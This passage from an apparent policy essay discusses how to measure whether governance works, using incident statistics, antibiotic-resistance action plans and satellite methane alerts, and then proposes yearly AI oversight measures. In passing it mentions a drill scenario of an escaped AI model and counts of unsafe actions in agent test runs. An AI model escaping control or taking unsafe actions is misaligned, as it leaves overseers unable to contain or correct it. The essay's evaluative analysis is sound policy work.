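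Drills can test a response without waiting for an incident. In the earlier example of an escaped model, the four organisations had plans that took 132 hours in total. A government could run an unannounced drill each year and record how long they actually took. The drills would need realistic scenarios of similar difficulty and the same scoring each time, or a faster response to an easier scenario could be mistaken for progress. A faster response in a drill shows that people are better prepared, but it doesn't show whether they would prevent harm in a real emergency.

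### Why counting harm takes years

The obvious test is to count serious incidents and see whether they become rarer. Unfortunately, small numbers vary a lot by chance. Suppose a country expects four serious AI incidents a year, and in the first year of a new arrangement it has two. If incidents occur independently and the underlying rate hasn't changed, the chance of seeing two or fewer is

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) = 0.0183 × 13 = 0.24

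So about one year in four would look this good without any improvement. A longer run of equally good results is more convincing.

| Years of counting | Incidents expected | Incidents seen | Chance of seeing that few if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 24% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 10% |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 5% |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2% |

Even four years may not be enough. If the arrangement halved the rate, the country would still see nine or more incidents in that time about 41% of the time by chance. Incidents also tend to cluster when many users share a model, so the counts would vary more than in this calculation. If AI use doubles while the number of incidents stays the same, each use has become half as risky, but the count doesn't show this progress. The evaluator therefore also needs a measure of use, such as the number of flights in aviation.

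Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether an arrangement reduces risk. If one is expected every 50 years, the chance of four years without one is 92%. If an arrangement halves the risk, that chance rises to 96%, a difference too small to detect from a four-year record.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. If a country averages 100 a year, chance alone would produce 75 or fewer in less than 1% of years. But a good arrangement encourages people to report near misses, so the number of reports may rise while the danger falls. Random checks of developers' logs would avoid this problem if the checkers were equally thorough each year.

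Frontier models change so quickly that a four-year count would mostly describe models that few people still used. Governments therefore have to rely partly on changes in behaviour, which show up sooner. This is reasonable if separate evidence links those changes to less harm. Two older efforts to manage diffuse risks show the many ways a plan or a warning can fail to produce a result.

### Antibiotic resistance: many plans, little money

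Antimicrobial resistance occurs when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. Each unnecessary prescription adds a little to the problem, as does heavy use on farms. Resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021. In 2015 the WHO's member states adopted a global action plan and agreed to write national ones. The global plan isn't legally binding and carries no penalties, so it is a fair test of what a distributed arrangement can do.

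The WHO and the international organisations for food (FAO), the environment (UNEP) and animal health (WOAH) survey governments every year. Their report *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2025) gives the results for 2024.

| What governments reported in 2024 | Countries, out of 194 |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 186 |
| Had a national plan | 170 |
| Were carrying it out | 124 |
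| Had costed and budgeted it and were monitoring progress | 54 |
| Had set aside money for it in the national budget | 18 |

Only 79 countries had reported a plan in 2017, so the arrangement was very successful at getting governments to write plans. But only 18 countries had money for the work in their national budgets. Of these, 16 were rich, and none was in either of the two poorer income groups. Some of the others must be paying for the work from health budgets or foreign aid, since many more say they are doing it. Governments also report these answers themselves, and WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH warn that this may bias them. The question about the national budget is probably the most reliable, because anyone can look up a budget.

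Evidence on whether the plans changed antibiotic use is mostly discouraging. *Impact of implementation of World Health Organization National Action Plans* (Miner, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared sales in 37 countries for two years before and after each plan began. On average, sales were 1.8% lower than the earlier trend predicted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results for individual countries ranged from a 38% fall in Indonesia to a 65% rise in Thailand. One reason may be that the plans required little. Of the 26 available in English, seven made lower use an explicit goal and only three set a measurable target.

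The study had no control group, and two years may be too short. In *An assessment of antimicrobial resistance national action plans*, O'Neill, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the staggered adoption of plans to compare 68 countries between 2014 and 2023, and also found no significant effect on total retail antibiotic sales. However, countries with better plans shifted about three percentage points of their sales to antibiotics that encourage resistance less. This is an improvement even if total sales don't fall, since some patients need antibiotics they can't get. But the shift took about seven years to appear, and two early adopters, Germany and Switzerland, accounted for it, so it may reflect those countries more than their plans.

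An analysis of 191 countries up to 2018 was more favourable. It associated each year of carrying out a plan with about 5% lower antibiotic use, while merely adopting a plan made no clear difference. The finding is not conclusive, because the analysis relied on governments' own accounts of whether they were carrying out their plans, but it suggests that evaluators should check whether plans are carried out, not just adopted.

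The results on farms are somewhat better. Between 2020 and 2022, antimicrobial use per kilogram of animal fell by 5% worldwide. It fell by 23% in Europe and 20% in Africa but rose by 43% in the Middle East. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of this change the plans caused.

Mishra (2025), in *Antibiotic resistance surges globally, UN health agency warns*, reports that one in six bacterial infections now resists standard antibiotics. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the combinations of bacteria and drugs that the WHO tracked. Things might have been worse without national plans to curb resistance, and *Evaluation of antimicrobial resistance governance across 193 countries* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to find out. It found that a country's resistance score began to improve about five years after the country adopted a plan,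 but it found no detectable change in antimicrobial use or deaths.

Chen and colleagues think the plans caused the improvement, and the result remained after they adjusted for the pandemic and for differences between countries. But their data end in 2021, so they could observe a fifth year only in countries that had a plan by 2016. It is also unclear how resistance would improve if antibiotic use didn't change. Better hygiene could explain it, but so could better laboratories. A laboratory that tests only patients whose treatment has failed will find a lot of resistance, and if it starts testing everyone, the measured rate will fall even though the bacteria are the same.

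The same research team scored the quality of each country's governance out of 100. EMJ's *AMR Governance Improving, But Resistance Still Rising* reports that the average rose from 30.7 to 44.5 between 2017 and 2022, with policies on paper improving faster than their implementation. An official who saw only that score would conclude that the arrangement was doing well.

A study can also get the order of events wrong. *Association between national action and trends in antibiotic resistance* (Jørgensen and colleagues, 2025) found that countries that did more against resistance had better trends, but it measured their action in 2016 and their trends from 2000 to 2016. Countries where trends were already improving may have found it easier to act.

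Governments now want to cut deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10% by 2030, a target that the World Health Assembly's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) repeats. This target commits them to a result, which a count of plans does not. They also want 60% of countries to have funded plans by 2030. In 2024, only 18 countries had money for their plans in their national budgets.

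### Methane leaks seen from space

Methane traps about 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over 20 years. Much of it escapes from oil and gas sites, where leaks can be cheap to repair but owners may not know about them. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which uses satellites to find large plumes and tells governments and companies where they are. UN News' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025) dates the system's launch to 2022, while IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* gives 2023.

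By October 2025 UNEP had sent over 3,500 alerts about leaks in 33 countries. OGN News reports that the share receiving a response rose from 1% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, a large improvement that still left almost nine in ten alerts unanswered. Bloomberg Philanthropies, which is helping to pay for an expansion, says the aim is 80% by 2030. Only ten countries had reached that rate when it announced the plan.

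Responding to an alert doesn't mean fixing the leak. When UNEP reported the 12% response rate, it had documented only 25 cases of mitigation, in ten countries. Dividing 25 by the 3,500 alerts would understate how often leaks are fixed, because several alerts can concern the same leak, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. A government could reach an 80% response rate by replying to every email without fixing any leaks.

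The number of leaks that stopped has since grown. Baker reports in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane 'super-emitters' since 2023* that 41 large sources in 11 countries have stopped leaking, six of them in 2026. Before they stopped, those sources had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. That figure does not measure how much methane the alerts prevented. To estimate that, UNEP would need to know how long each leak would otherwise have continued.

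Even so, this is better evidence than exists for most governance schemes. The satellites that detect a plume can later show whether it has gone, so nobody has to rely on the operator's account. UNEP can trace the process from alert to reply to repair. Some leaks would have stopped without an alert, for example because of scheduled maintenance. A comparison with similar leaks that prompted no alert would show how many.

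The effect on the climate is harder to see. S&P Global reported in October 2025 that methane levels were still rising, although 160 signatories had joined a global pledge to cut emissions. It would be unfair to judge the alerts by this rise, since cattle, rice fields and wetlands also produce methane, but it is a fairer test of the pledge, which covers all human sources.

The difference between 12% and 80% probably depends more on the people receiving the alerts than on the satellites. The IEA suggests that further measures may be needed to turn alerts into action, and it wrote its guide for governments that receive the alerts. A warning system for AI would face the same problem. If it sent a hospital a notice about a faulty model, someone there would need to be responsible for reading it, have the authority to switch the model off, and have a way to manage without it.

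### Measures for AI that outsiders could check every year

A faulty AI model that many firms share resembles a methane leak, because it has an owner who can be warned and testers can check whether the fault is gone. The loss of clinical skill is more like antibiotic resistance, because thousands of people contribute to it and the results take years to appear. Any yearly set of measures should include both kinds of risk.

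| Yearly measure | How to calculate it | Public data in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finding to shared warning | Median days from discovering a problem to warning the people it affects, with the days before discovery shown separately | Dates for a few incidents; no regular figures |
| Share of warnings answered | Share that receive a reply within 30 days, and share that lead to a confirmed fix | None across the industry |
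| Commitments verified by outsiders | Promises that a separate checker has confirmed, divided by all promises in force | Partial; researchers scored the 2023 White House promises once, using what companies had published |
| Rate of unsafe actions | Unsafe actions per thousand runs in a random sample of developers' logs | Results for single tests, such as 10 of 122 runs at the UK institute; no random samples |
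| Dependence on the largest suppliers | Share of critical services that rely on the three most-used models | British surveys of finance in 2022 and 2024, based on how often firms named each supplier |
| Skill without AI | Average score of a random sample of clinicians working unaided | Individual studies; no national series |

A measure of delay should separate the time before a company discovers an incident from any delay afterwards. The 81 days before the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip, for example, include both. Counting only the delay after discovery would reward a company for not searching its logs, which is also a weakness of the state laws' deadlines.

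Answers and fixes should also be reported together, or companies will learn to reply promptly and change nothing. The number of verified promises should likewise appear next to the number made, because a company could otherwise raise its percentage of verified promises by dropping the ones that are hardest to check.

None of these measures proves that harm has fallen. Delay, answers and verification describe behaviour, and dependence describes exposure to a failure. The rate of unsafe actions is closer to harm but mostly covers near misses. Only unaided skill measures a harm directly. Together, the measures would still reveal fairly quickly if the arrangement were failing. For example, if most warnings were still unanswered after three years, the arrangement would not be working, however many warnings it had sent.

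Whoever runs the arrangement should record the starting figures and say in advance what would count as failure. They might promise, for instance, that within three years half of all warnings will lead to a confirmed fix, and that governments will consider a legal duty to respond if that target is missed. Choosing the threshold afterwards makes it too easy to pick one the arrangement has already met.

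Some of the data could arrive soon. The auditors that companies must hire under the US accord could state which promises they checked and what they found. California's first summary of incident reports, due in 2027, could provide the first regular figures on delay if it lists how many days the developer took to discover each incident and how many to report it.
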